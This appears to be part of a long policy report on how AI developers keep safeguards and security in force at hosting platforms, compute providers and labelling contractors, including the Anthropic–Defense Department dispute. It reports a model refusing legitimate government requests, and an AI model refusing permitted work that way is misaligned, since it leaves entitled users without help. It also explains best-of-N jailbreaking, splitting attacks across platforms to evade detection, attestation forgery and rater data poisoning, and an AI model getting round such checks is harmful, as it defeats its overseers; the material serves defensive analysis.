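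The other trackers look worst from a developer's point of view. According to noyb, Outlier's pages sent workers' IP addresses, contact details and a record of the pages they visited to services belonging to Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn. Centrum.cz cautions that this doesn't prove anybody used the data for advertising. But these trackers have no obvious role in protecting a confidential project, and a rival of Meta that buys labelling through Outlier probably wouldn't want Meta's software on the page. A developer could ban third-party trackers from any page that shows its work, and its engineers could check compliance by opening an account and inspecting what the page sends.

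It is up to the four countries' regulators to decide whether the monitoring is legal. European regulators generally doubt that workers can freely consent when refusing may cost them their jobs, and the same argument could apply to freelancers who need the income. Regulators also ask whether a company collects more data than it needs. Baker McKenzie's *EMEA HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter July 2026* (2026) reports that Spain's regulator fined a company that made drivers install work apps on their own phones, because the apps collected more data than the driving required. Spain's Supreme Court, however, accepted video evidence of a worker's theft where the cameras were visible and marked by signs.

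Monitoring can also affect who counts as the employer. If the labelling firm keeps the recordings and sends the client only total hours, the client learns little about individual workers and controls none of them. If the client receives each worker's screenshots, as the plaintiffs say Mercor's clients did, a court could treat that as direct supervision. A developer can usually get what it needs without monitoring workers' computers, because its own workspace already records who opened which task and for how long.

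## Keeping safeguards in force on someone else's hosting platform

When another company hosts a developer's model, the developer may have no record of how people use it. The developer still wants its safety requirements to apply there. The main ones are misuse filters and a usage policy, which lists prohibited uses.

### Three hosting set-ups

In a developer-run service, the developer rents machines but runs the model itself and sells access under its own name. In a cloud-run service, a cloud company sells the model through its own accounts, as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry do with Claude. In an on-site installation, the developer gives a customer or foreign partner a copy of the weights to run. Anthropic supplies Claude Gov, a version of Claude for US national security work, in roughly this way.

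A customer's bill doesn't always show who handles its stored conversations. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Amazon's customers can buy Claude through "Claude Platform on AWS", where Anthropic handles the stored conversations, or through Bedrock, where the conversations stay with AWS.

The table compares the set-ups for Claude. The cloud-run column describes Claude Fable, the most capable series on general sale. The on-site column is based on facts about Claude Gov that a US court treated as undisputed in August 2026.

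| | Developer-run service | Cloud-run service | On-site installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the misuse filters? | Anthropic | Anthropic's filters come with the model; AWS and Google add their own | Anthropic trains limits into the model; a separate monitor scores prompts but can't block them |
| Who sees and keeps the logs? | Anthropic, normally for 30 days | AWS or Google on their own platforms; unclear for Microsoft | The customer's side; Anthropic sees neither prompts nor scores |
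| Who can ban a user? | Anthropic | AWS can suspend an account; Anthropic's own power is unclear | The customer |
| Who installs updates? | Anthropic | Probably the cloud company, using versions that Anthropic supplies | The customer or its contractors, after testing |
| Who can switch the model off? | Anthropic, or the compute provider by cutting off the machines | The cloud company, at its own decision or Anthropic's request | The customer |

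Anthropic has the most control in the service it runs itself. Its staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a log they can't alter records each access. The compute provider could in principle tamper with a filter, much as Habryka feared it could take the weights, but it normally has no role in deciding who uses Claude.

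When a cloud provider runs Anthropic's models, Anthropic's filters are included with them. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* distinguishes Google's own filter for images of child sexual abuse from the filters "shipped directly with Anthropic's models". On Bedrock, AWS owns and operates the accounts that hold each developer's models, and the developers cannot access those accounts. A developer can therefore supply a new filter but probably depends on AWS to install it.

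In *Covered Models*, Anthropic promises that its usage policy, real-time filters and "enforcement systems" apply to all Fable traffic, including traffic on the cloud platforms. Anthropic doesn't explain how it would act against an account that belongs to AWS, but it decides which Claude customers may opt out of data storage, so it has some influence over individual customers. Anthropic explains how to turn on storage for each Azure subscription in Microsoft Foundry, but not who then holds the conversations.

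The developer has the least control over an on-site installation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" Claude Gov after delivery. To fix a weakness, it has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Defense Department test before use. If someone found a way around the model's limits, the installed copy would stay vulnerable until the customer chose to replace it.

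A foreign partner with a copy of the weights would have the same freedom, and its government might order it to ignore the developer's policy. A developer could use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it. The key that decrypts the weights would then be released only to approved machines, but the developer would have to build this in before delivering the weights.

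### Why the logs matter

Some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of passing the filter, 500 independent attempts have about a 92% chance of at least one success. A filter that judges each request separately may miss the pattern, whereas someone looking at a month of traffic would see 500 nearly identical requests. An attacker can also split the requests between Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own service, so that each company holds only part of the evidence.

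AWS changed its approach to logs at least twice in 2026. In early June, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, only software checked for misuse, and no person could read customers' prompts. AWS stored no prompts but could share statistics from its filters with developers. Anthropic then made 30 days' storage a condition of using Fable 5. InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS warned customers who opted in that their data would leave its security boundary. InfoQ also reported that keeping data inside the boundary had helped Bedrock pass companies' legal and purchasing reviews.

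By November AWS had brought the work back in-house. AWS now keeps all traffic from Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its own staff may review what the filters flag. It shares none of the stored conversations with developers. The provision on sharing statistics no longer appears.

According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock blocks requests to Fable unless the customer has switched on storage and review. This enforces Anthropic's storage rule better than a promise from each customer would.

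The rule covers only some of the traffic on Bedrock. AWS keeps nothing from older Claude models such as Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses. For most OpenAI models it stores only conversations that a filter has flagged, so it does not store the conversation if the filter misses an attack. Some Fable customers are exempt until 31 December 2026, while Anthropic builds a different system for them.

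### Following one misuse report

The following case is invented but uses the published rules. On 1 October a criminal uses a coding app to write ransomware. A start-up runs the app and buys Claude Fable 5.1 through Bedrock. The ransomware hits a hospital, whose security team finds part of the criminal's chat with Claude and sends it to Anthropic on 27 October.

If a criminal uses Anthropic's model through AWS, the conversation won't appear in Anthropic's own logs. If Anthropic has only a fragment of the conversation, and it doesn't show which platform the criminal used, Anthropic has to ask Amazon, Google and Microsoft. AWS's published rules on abuse contain no procedure or deadline for a request from a developer. The companies may have agreed on one privately, but if they haven't, the request could wait in a general support queue.

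AWS then has to find the conversation before about 31 October, when the 30-day storage period ends. Anthropic allows longer storage during a safety investigation, but AWS's published rules mention no such exception. If the start-up had used Opus 4.8, or had an exemption from storage, the conversation would not have been stored.

If AWS finds the criminal's request, its staff must decide whether the request broke a policy that Anthropic wrote. That policy applies to the start-up because AWS's terms require customers to follow each developer's rules, according to ConductAtlas' *Layered Model Provider Acceptable Use Policy*. But a security firm might ask for the same code to test a client's defences. AWS acknowledges that safety mechanisms can't tell malicious intent from legitimate business need, so its reviewers would have to consider the customer's explanation as well as the text.

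AWS asks for that explanation by emailing the address on the start-up's account. It may suspend the start-up for breaking the rules or failing to answer, but this would also cut off the app's other users. AWS therefore has a reason to let the start-up deal with the criminal, whom only the start-up can identify. Even the start-up may have only an email address and a stolen card number. Anthropic might have a claim against the start-up under Claude's licence terms, but it has no contract with the criminal, who agreed only to the start-up's terms.

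If the start-up closes the criminal's account, the criminal can open another one with a different app, or with Anthropic directly, because AWS's published rules don't require anyone to tell Anthropic who the criminal was. Anthropic also may never see the full conversation, which would make it harder to improve its filters. In June it was able to train a filter against the technique that led to Fable 5's withdrawal because it knew what the technique was.

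A developer could prevent several of these delays through its contract with the cloud company. The cloud company could promise to preserve matching conversations within an hour of a request and to report back within two working days. It could share a coded identifier for a banned user, to let the developer recognise the same person elsewhere without learning their name. It could also require customers who resell the model to keep records of their own users and to close accounts when asked. Customers would have to agree to this in advance, and privacy law might limit what the cloud company could pass on.

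*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society. Among possible improvements to AI security, these leaders ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, and response plans suited to different ways of deploying models third in cost-effectiveness. Some of the study's researchers work for firms that sell AI security services, though RAND, the research institute behind the study, had independent reviewers check for bias.

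*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes another approach, which Anthropic is taking with large companies. These customers will be able to keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems will search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and send any warnings directly to the customer, without any Anthropic employee needing to read anything. Anthropic began a phased introduction in autumn 2026 and plans to offer the system on the cloud platforms too.

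Warning the customer should work well when a bank's employee goes rogue or a thief steals its password, because the bank wants to know and can act immediately. It would fail if the customer were the criminal, since the criminal would receive the warning. Anthropic reduces that risk by choosing which customers are eligible. It hasn't said whether it will keep a record of the warnings, which it would need to notice the same attacker at several customers.

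### Comparing the same model on different platforms

We found no published study that tests one model's safeguards across several platforms, though one may exist. In October 2024 Anthropic listed "maintaining cross-platform consistency" as a subject that needed more research. It has also warned investors that its customer checks vary by access channel, which suggests that the problem remains.

The nearest real-world example is from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Claude Gov had looser limits, and Anthropic worked with its partners to give the CDC a suitable model. This shows that safeguards can differ between versions of Claude, but it is little evidence of whether an identical version behaves the same way on Amazon's and Google's platforms.

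A developer could compare safeguards across hosting platforms fairly cheaply by opening ordinary customer accounts on each one and sending the same 1,000 harmful requests to the same version of the model. If one platform blocked 95% and another 90%, the difference would be too large to be due to chance. The test should also include attacks spread over many requests, because detecting them depends on what each platform stores and who reviews it, which is where the platforms differ most. The developer would need the cloud companies' permission, or they might suspend its test accounts before it finished. The companies should also agree not to give those accounts special treatment.

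### When the customer rejects the usage policy

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had a dispute over the usage policy for Claude Gov. The policy was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", the latter meaning, broadly, the use of weapons that kill without human control. These limits were in force when the department gave Anthropic a security clearance for top secret work and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

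Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two limits and couldn't see how the department used the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit".

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats conflicted, since the department would be treating Claude as dangerous in the first case and essential in the second.

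Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell services to the military. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have made them choose between those contracts and Anthropic, which relies on them for chips and much of its revenue. A dispute over a small part of Anthropic's business could therefore have put the rest at risk.

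The government argued that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful military operations its product may support. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in March that the department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party", and that this party might disable or change the model during combat. He also said Anthropic had told the department to call it in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Thayer (2026) made a milder version of the argument on behalf of the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

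Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that the law hadn't caught up with the surveillance AI made possible. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic also showed that it couldn't reach the installed model, and the government eventually dropped its claim that the company could. The day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a draft agreement: "I think we are very close here."

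The department used two separate laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
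| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, by two votes to one |
| Reasoning | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and had no evidence of likely sabotage | The government could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task, even without bad intent |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the label | Label in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

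Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and hadn't given it a fair chance to respond before imposing the penalties. She also found that the law didn't allow Hegseth to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court decided a narrower question under the broader law. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and on the department's fear that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. They found that Claude's potential to cause a problem was enough, whatever Anthropic intended. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law required malicious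 intent too.

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the appeals court judges thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if Anthropic couldn't access the model after delivery. This matters to developers because trained limits are the only safeguard in an on-site installation that works without the customer's help, and the ruling lets the government treat them as a defect that justifies excluding the supplier. The court's fear of a refusal was more plausible than the claim of sabotage, since models do refuse legitimate requests. But the incident at the CDC involved the commercial model, and the department could test Claude Gov before relying on it.

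Anthropic refused the new terms but still had no control over the copy already in use. Hegseth ordered it to keep serving the department for up to six months, and it couldn't have shut down the installed model anyway. The military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The report doesn't show whether any of that use crossed Anthropic's two limits, and Anthropic can't see the prompts. Michael said that by 20 November the department was no longer using Claude for "war activities".

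On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

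Until the court decides, the label restricts the use of Claude in defence contracts, including by subcontractors. According to Mondaq, a contractor has to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells it to in writing. A contractor may still use Claude for unrelated work, but it now has to know which of its suppliers have built Claude into their products.

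## Checking that the contractor complies

After signing a contract, a developer has to find out whether the provider does what it promised. For example, the sample clause on badges gives a provider one hour to cancel the badge of anyone who leaves. A developer could check this in several ways, which differ in how old the evidence is when the developer reads it and in who pays the person who collected it.

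### From questionnaires to live logs

The table runs roughly from the weakest kind of evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows about the badge rule | Age when read | Who pays the checker | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The provider says it cancels badges on time | Up to a year | Nobody checks | The person answering is mistaken or lying |
| Certificate or audit report | An outsider found a working procedure | Months, sometimes almost two years | Provider | The check leaves out the site or control that matters |
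| On-site audit | Certain leavers' badges no longer open the door | Days | Developer | The provider tidies up for the visit |
| Live logs | When each badge stopped working | Seconds or minutes | Developer pays people to read them | The provider's system omits or alters an entry |
| Remote attestation | Nothing, because it covers only a machine's hardware and software | Seconds | Developer runs the check; the chip maker vouches for the chip | Someone tampers with the hardware |

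A questionnaire costs almost nothing, but it shows only what the provider is willing to put in writing. A false written answer can support a legal claim later. CoreWeave lets its standard customers send one questionnaire a year, though the person who fills it in may never have seen the controls it covers, such as the badge system.

The two best-known outside checks are SOC 2 and ISO 27001. SOC 2 is an accounting firm's report on a service company's controls, using criteria from the American accountants' professional body. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. To test the badge rule, the accountants might list everyone who left in that period, pick 25 names and compare each person's last day with the day their badge stopped working. They then describe their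 tests and any exceptions.

These reports go out of date quickly. If a report covers the calendar year 2025 and a developer reads it in November 2026, its evidence is between about 10 and 22 months old. Providers often cover the gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but they write it themselves, so it is little better evidence than a questionnaire.

The provider decides which services and sites a SOC 2 report covers, and it can leave out its subcontractors. A report on a cloud company that rents its data halls might not cover the landlord's security guards. A developer should read the scope first, then the exceptions. CoreWeave's standard terms promise only summaries of audit reports, which may leave out the exceptions.

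ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller check each year. The company chooses which part of its business to certify and explains which of the standard's listed controls it leaves out. The certificate shows that the company assesses its risks and follows its own procedures, so a provider could pass even if its procedure allowed a week to cancel an access badge.

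For both SOC 2 and ISO 27001, the provider chooses and pays the auditor, who has an incentive to please the provider and be rehired. Professional rules limit the harm from this conflict of interest, but a developer with enough bargaining power should ask to choose the auditor, or at least the list of tests. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better protocols for auditing AI companies seventh among the most important improvements to AI security.

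For an on-site audit, the developer sends its own staff or a firm it has hired. The auditors can test, for example, whether a former employee's cancelled badge still opens the door. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how governments could check one another's AI projects and concludes that physical inspections can often substitute for technical checks that don't exist yet. But the developer needs a right to enter. EU banks get this right under DORA, but the main texts of CoreWeave's contracts with Meta and OpenAI don't include it. Visits also need to be unannounced and repeated. If guards prop a door open on one day in ten, a single unannounced visit has a 10% chance of catching them, and twelve visits spread over a year have a 72% chance of catching them at least once. A provider with several tenants will resist frequent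 surprise visits because the inspectors might see other customers' equipment.

Live logs avoid most of the delay. The provider's badge and login systems send each record to the developer as it happens, so the developer could see on Friday evening that a leaver's badge still works. But the provider runs the systems that write the records, so live logs would fail in Habryka's scenario, where a cloud company's espionage team alters the access logs. Tamper-evident logs help a little. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so deleting an entry later breaks the chain. They don't help if the system never recorded the event.

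The developer can learn more from logs by comparing records that different companies keep. Suppose its own software shows that a server went offline for twenty minutes at 2:10 a.m., while the provider's door log shows nobody in the hall. The server may have crashed, but the developer can now ask the provider about those twenty minutes.

### How remote attestation works

While a model runs on an ordinary machine, its weights sit unencrypted in memory. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) explains that the operating system, the software that divides a server among customers and the cloud company's administrative tools can all read them. Confidential computing uses the chip to block this access, and remote attestation lets a distant developer check that the protection is on.

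Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the process on a server with Intel processors and Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Combined with the release of a key for the weights, it works like this:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts it with a key that the provider's software never receives. The Nvidia chip starts in a matching mode. The hardware also encrypts traffic between the processor and the Nvidia chips, and among the Nvidia chips themselves.
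2. The processor computes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the software it loads into the protected area. Changing a single character of that software produces a different fingerprint.
3. The processor and the Nvidia chip each sign a report, using keys that trace back to their makers. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that the Nvidia chip hands over its public keys, which form a chain of certificates. By following the chain, the developer can confirm that the chip is genuine and has its confidential mode switched on.
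4. The developer's own key server, which can be in another country, checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.
5. If everything matches, the key server sends the key that decrypts the weights through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area. If anything differs, it sends nothing, and the provider is left with files it can't read.

If one of the provider's administrators adds a tool that copies memory to the approved software, the fingerprint changes and the developer's server withholds the key. The same check could enforce a safety requirement on a hosting platform. If the approved software includes the developer's misuse filter, a platform that removed the filter could not start the model.

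Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on the same eight-chip server with the protection on and off to measure how much speed was lost. A well-configured model lost about 1–3% of its speed when answering users, but unadjusted standard software lost 30–40%. Training lost 10–13%, because the chips exchange far more data during training and the hardware has to encrypt it all. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, and they did not test whether the protection works.

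On the $1 billion-a-year contract assumed earlier, those figures come to about $10–30 million a year for serving users and $100–130 million for training. If theft could cost the developer $4 billion, protection for training would have to cut the yearly chance of theft by roughly three percentage points to pay for itself, compared with less than one point for serving. A developer that counts only its own losses may therefore leave its training runs unprotected, even though they hold its unreleased models.

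### Threats that remain

Attestation protects weights much better against a provider's remote administrators than against its technicians, who have physical access to the machines. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built equipment for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory chips. An earlier study had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted the key that a fully updated Intel machine uses to sign its attestation reports, and could then sign false ones. They also presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as if it came from theirs, so work running with no protection passed the check.

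The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, which an outsider would struggle to get but a cloud company's own staff may have. Intel (2025) responded that its protection is not meant to stop such physical attacks. AMD takes the same position, and Chuang and colleagues advise customers to make sure they trust their cloud company. Attestation therefore depends on guards, cameras and locked racks, which a developer can check only with the older kinds of evidence.

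A valid report also doesn't show where the machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. A provider could move a server to a badly guarded building, and the server would still pass. The developer can reduce this risk by recording the identity of every processor at installation and releasing keys only to those on the list, as some services began doing after the attack became known. The developer could also ask for location checks that time a chip's responses to servers around the world. Scher and Thiergart warn that a thief who extracted the chip's private key could fake its location too.

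The developer also has to trust the chip makers. Anyone who stole or misused Nvidia's signing keys could make a fake chip look genuine. For some of its machines, Google Cloud lets customers have Intel rather than Google check the reports, but Intel also makes the processors that produce them.

A matching fingerprint shows only that the machine runs the approved software, so a machine will still pass the check if that software has a flaw that leaks the weights.

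VentureBeat suggested that customers of Nvidia's newest systems could verify their security cryptographically instead of relying on contractual trust in cloud providers. This is fair for the software, but the developer still needs a contract, and a way to enforce it, to cover anything a technician can do by hand.

### Which chips support it

Support varies by chip maker. The table's entries for the H100, Trainium, AMD's chips and older TPUs come from elsiejang1's survey from early 2026.

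| Chip | Confidential computing on the chip itself |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Yes, since 2023, but not for large-scale training; the chip restricts access to its own memory without encrypting it |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Yes, including encrypted traffic between chips |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | Yes, across a rack of 72 chips |
| Google TPUs up to the seventh generation | No |
| Google TPU 8tx | Announced in November 2026; not yet available |
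| Amazon Trainium | No; Amazon isolates the server and can attest its software |
| AMD Instinct | No; relies on protection in the processor beside it |

The information on Vera Rubin comes from Nvidia, which has said that attesting dozens of chips and switches as one system is a challenge, according to the programme of CC Summit (2026). CoreWeave, Lambda, Microsoft, Nscale and SpaceXAI are among the providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*. The last four are also on Anthropic's list of named suppliers.

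Google's entry into this market matters more for Anthropic, since about 60% of the amounts stated for its eight named suppliers are for TPUs or for Amazon capacity that includes Trainium. The 8tx uses an AMD processor to check each TPU's identity and settings before giving it access to protected memory, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. Google plans to let selected customers install the 8tx in their own buildings, and one of its executives argued that the technology makes it harder for a site's staff to reach sensitive data, even in other companies' facilities. That claim needs testing because the processor comes from the same AMD generation that Chuang and colleagues attacked, and Google hasn't published enough detail to show whether the 8tx has further defences. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still lists the 8tx as "Coming soon".

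### The SL5 standard

The most demanding public proposal for protecting model weights covers the buildings as well as the chips. It is a standard for reaching SL5, the highest of five security levels that RAND defined in 2024, which should withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes engineers from AI companies and data centres, released a preliminary draft in spring 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assume an attacker with 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

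The standard requires every machine that can read the weights to be inside a sealed area called a Weight Enclave. Each enclave must sit in one physical facility and have no direct network link to another enclave. The surrounding network, where researchers work, has no internet connection. The standard therefore suits training, research and a developer's internal use of its models, but a site that serves public users could not meet it as written.

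Only tested and signed software may run in an enclave, and engineers may not write code there interactively. The chips must block unsigned software and continually prove what they are running, with tamper-evident logs. Thiergart and colleagues also want to stop attackers from combining several approved operations into one that leaks weights, which current chips can't prevent. They noted that even Blackwell relies on the processor beside it to isolate its memory, and that chip makers' commercial protections don't cover physical attacks.

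A hardware device limits how much data can leave the enclave. Larger transfers, such as a copy of the model for another site, have to travel on encrypted disks. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, so Anthropic might have to change how it uses Amazon's cluster, which spans three states.

### What SL5 would require of a rented site

At a site like Lake Mariner, several companies would have to agree to these rules. Only people who have passed the highest of five levels of vetting may enter the protected zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. TeraWulf's guards and electricians and Fluidstack's technicians would have to pass that vetting, which the standard requires every 13 months, or work under constant escort. The developer would probably need its own cleared staff at the site around the clock to provide those escorts.

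The building's protected zone also needs interlocking double doors, alarms and shielding against radio signals, and it can't have windows unless safety codes require them. Thiergart and colleagues stress that developers can't add such features at short notice, so a tenant should write them into the lease before construction starts. The standard also bans wireless devices from the zone, along with cameras and microphones used for remote collaboration. A developer that planned to watch repairs by video would have to establish whether the ban covers its cameras.

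The provider could no longer log in remotely to diagnose a fault, because the network has no outside connection, and it could not install its own monitoring software without the developer's approval and signature. The duties must also bind every relevant subcontractor, so Fluidstack's lease with TeraWulf would need to repeat them.

The standard lets the site's own security manager certify that the zone meets the rules. At a rented site, that person may work for the landlord, who could lose a tenant by admitting a fault. The draft lists as open questions whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance and whether private companies can vet people well enough without a government's help. A developer could at least insist on making the certification decision itself.

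Some suppliers already know what to expect. The draft's acknowledgements list Fluidstack's security chief, Jason Kichen, and Anthropic's Jason Clinton as contributors, though this doesn't mean either endorses all of it.

### The limit on outgoing data

The limit on outgoing data works because a model is much larger than the text it produces. Two terabytes of weights are 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Sending them takes about 18.5 days at 10 megabits a second and about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

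The draft gives no figure for the limit, so the developer has to choose one. In the table, each token (a word fragment) is assumed to take up four bytes, and each user or AI agent is assumed to receive 30 tokens a second.

| Limit | Time to send 2 TB | Time if the thief compresses it to 0.5 TB | Answers it can carry at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | About 10,000 |
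| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | About 1,000 |

The third column matters because a thief may accept a less precise copy. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, and the result is often still useful. A thief with access to enclaves at two sites could take half the model from each, which halves the time. But a thief who wants to avoid notice has to share the line with normal traffic. If that traffic already uses half the capacity, stealing the full model at 10 megabits takes 37 days.

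The limit on outbound traffic mainly delays a leak, so its value depends on how quickly somebody would notice one. If a developer reviews traffic every week, a delay of 185 days is ample and one of 4.6 days is too short. The developer can set a lower limit if it sends out less data, for example by removing the model's private reasoning from answers before they leave the enclave, as the draft suggests.

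### Who runs the limiter

The draft doesn't specify whether the developer or the provider should operate the device that enforces the limit. In a typical bare-metal service, the provider operates the network, so its engineers could raise the limit or run a cable around the device. If the developer operates the device, the provider's technicians still have physical access to it, and the developer may have nobody on site to notice tampering.

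The draft's rules on encryption between buildings offer a model for solving this, because they require two devices in a row from different suppliers. A developer could do the same with limiters, running one while the provider runs the other. The weights could then leave quickly only if both companies failed or cooperated in the theft. Each company could also count outgoing data separately, and a mismatch would show that something was wrong. Equipment that physically can't exceed the limit would be safer than a setting that an administrator can change.

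The limiter also has to cover every network connection that leaves the site. The servers' management controllers often have a separate connection, as do cooling and power systems. A fast link left open for remote repairs would make the limit on the main line useless. A limiter also can't stop a technician from carrying out a disk, so the draft pairs it with escorts and encrypted storage.

The developer can test the main line without relying on the provider, by sending a gigabyte of random numbers from inside the enclave to a computer outside and timing the transfer. At 10 megabits a second, the file should take about 13 minutes. If it arrives in ten seconds, the limit isn't working. Scher and Thiergart considered similar limits as a way for countries to check that a group of chips isn't taking part in a large training run. They thought modest changes to existing technology would probably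 be enough, but inspectors would still need physical access and continued monitoring.

### What a developer can check about labelling work

Attestation works because identical copies of a program have the same fingerprint. Human ratings cannot be checked this way, because two careful raters can disagree about whether an answer is rude. An odd rating might come from a careless worker, a dishonest one, or one who noticed something the others missed.

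| Question | Machine at a compute provider | Worker at a labelling firm |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the one the developer approved? | The chip's signed identity | A face check at the start; someone else can take over afterwards |
| Is it doing the approved work? | The software's fingerprint | Hidden test questions and comparisons between workers |
| Has confidential material left? | Traffic counts, a limit on outgoing data and searches at the door | Records of which files the worker opened; a phone photo leaves no trace |
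| Is anyone coming to harm? | Usually a question about site staff | Hours in the workspace, use of counselling and interviews |

Hidden test questions are good at catching carelessness but poor at catching sabotage. If a worker gets 10% of answers wrong, 50 questions with known answers have a 99.5% chance of exposing at least one mistake. But suppose a rival pays a worker to corrupt one answer in a thousand, perhaps to teach the model to trust a particular website. Checking 50 random answers has only about a 5% chance of including a corrupted one, and reaching 95% would take about 3,000 checks. Even then, the reviewer would have to recognise the corrupted answer as wrong.

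Thiergart and colleagues treat external data as a possible attack. Their standard would hold it in a separate area until software has screened it and people have reviewed anything suspicious. But they describe reliably detecting malicious data as an open research problem and say that today's best methods would not stop a sophisticated attacker. A developer can check the software on a rented chip far more reliably than it can check whether a large set of ratings is honest.

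To find out whether a worker dreads the next shift or a manager discourages counselling, the developer has to ask people, because even records from its own workspace cannot show this. Scher and Thiergart expected interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking AI agreements between countries, because these methods can reveal many kinds of violation and have strong precedents.

Interviews fail when workers fear for their jobs, as some did at Sama, but former workers have less to lose by talking. A developer that receives staffing lists, as OpenAI's measures require, knows who has left a project. With those workers' consent, it could collect contact details, call ten of them every few months without the contractor's managers present, and compare their accounts with the contractor's answers to the same questions.

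## Enforcing the terms and leaving the contract

When a developer learns of a breach from an audit, a log or a former worker, it has to decide how strongly to respond. Its options range from a written complaint to ending the contract. The stronger ones usually need more proof and time, and several are of little use once somebody has copied a model.

### From a complaint to termination

This example uses the sample clause that gives a compute provider one hour to cancel a departing worker's badge, and again assumes a contract worth $1 billion a year. On 5 June the developer receives the May records, which show that a technician left on Friday 8 May and that the technician's badge still worked on Monday 11 May. The table lists what the developer could do. The times are typical, and a contract can change most of them.

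| Step | What the developer must prove | How long it takes | When it comes too late |
|---|---|---|---|
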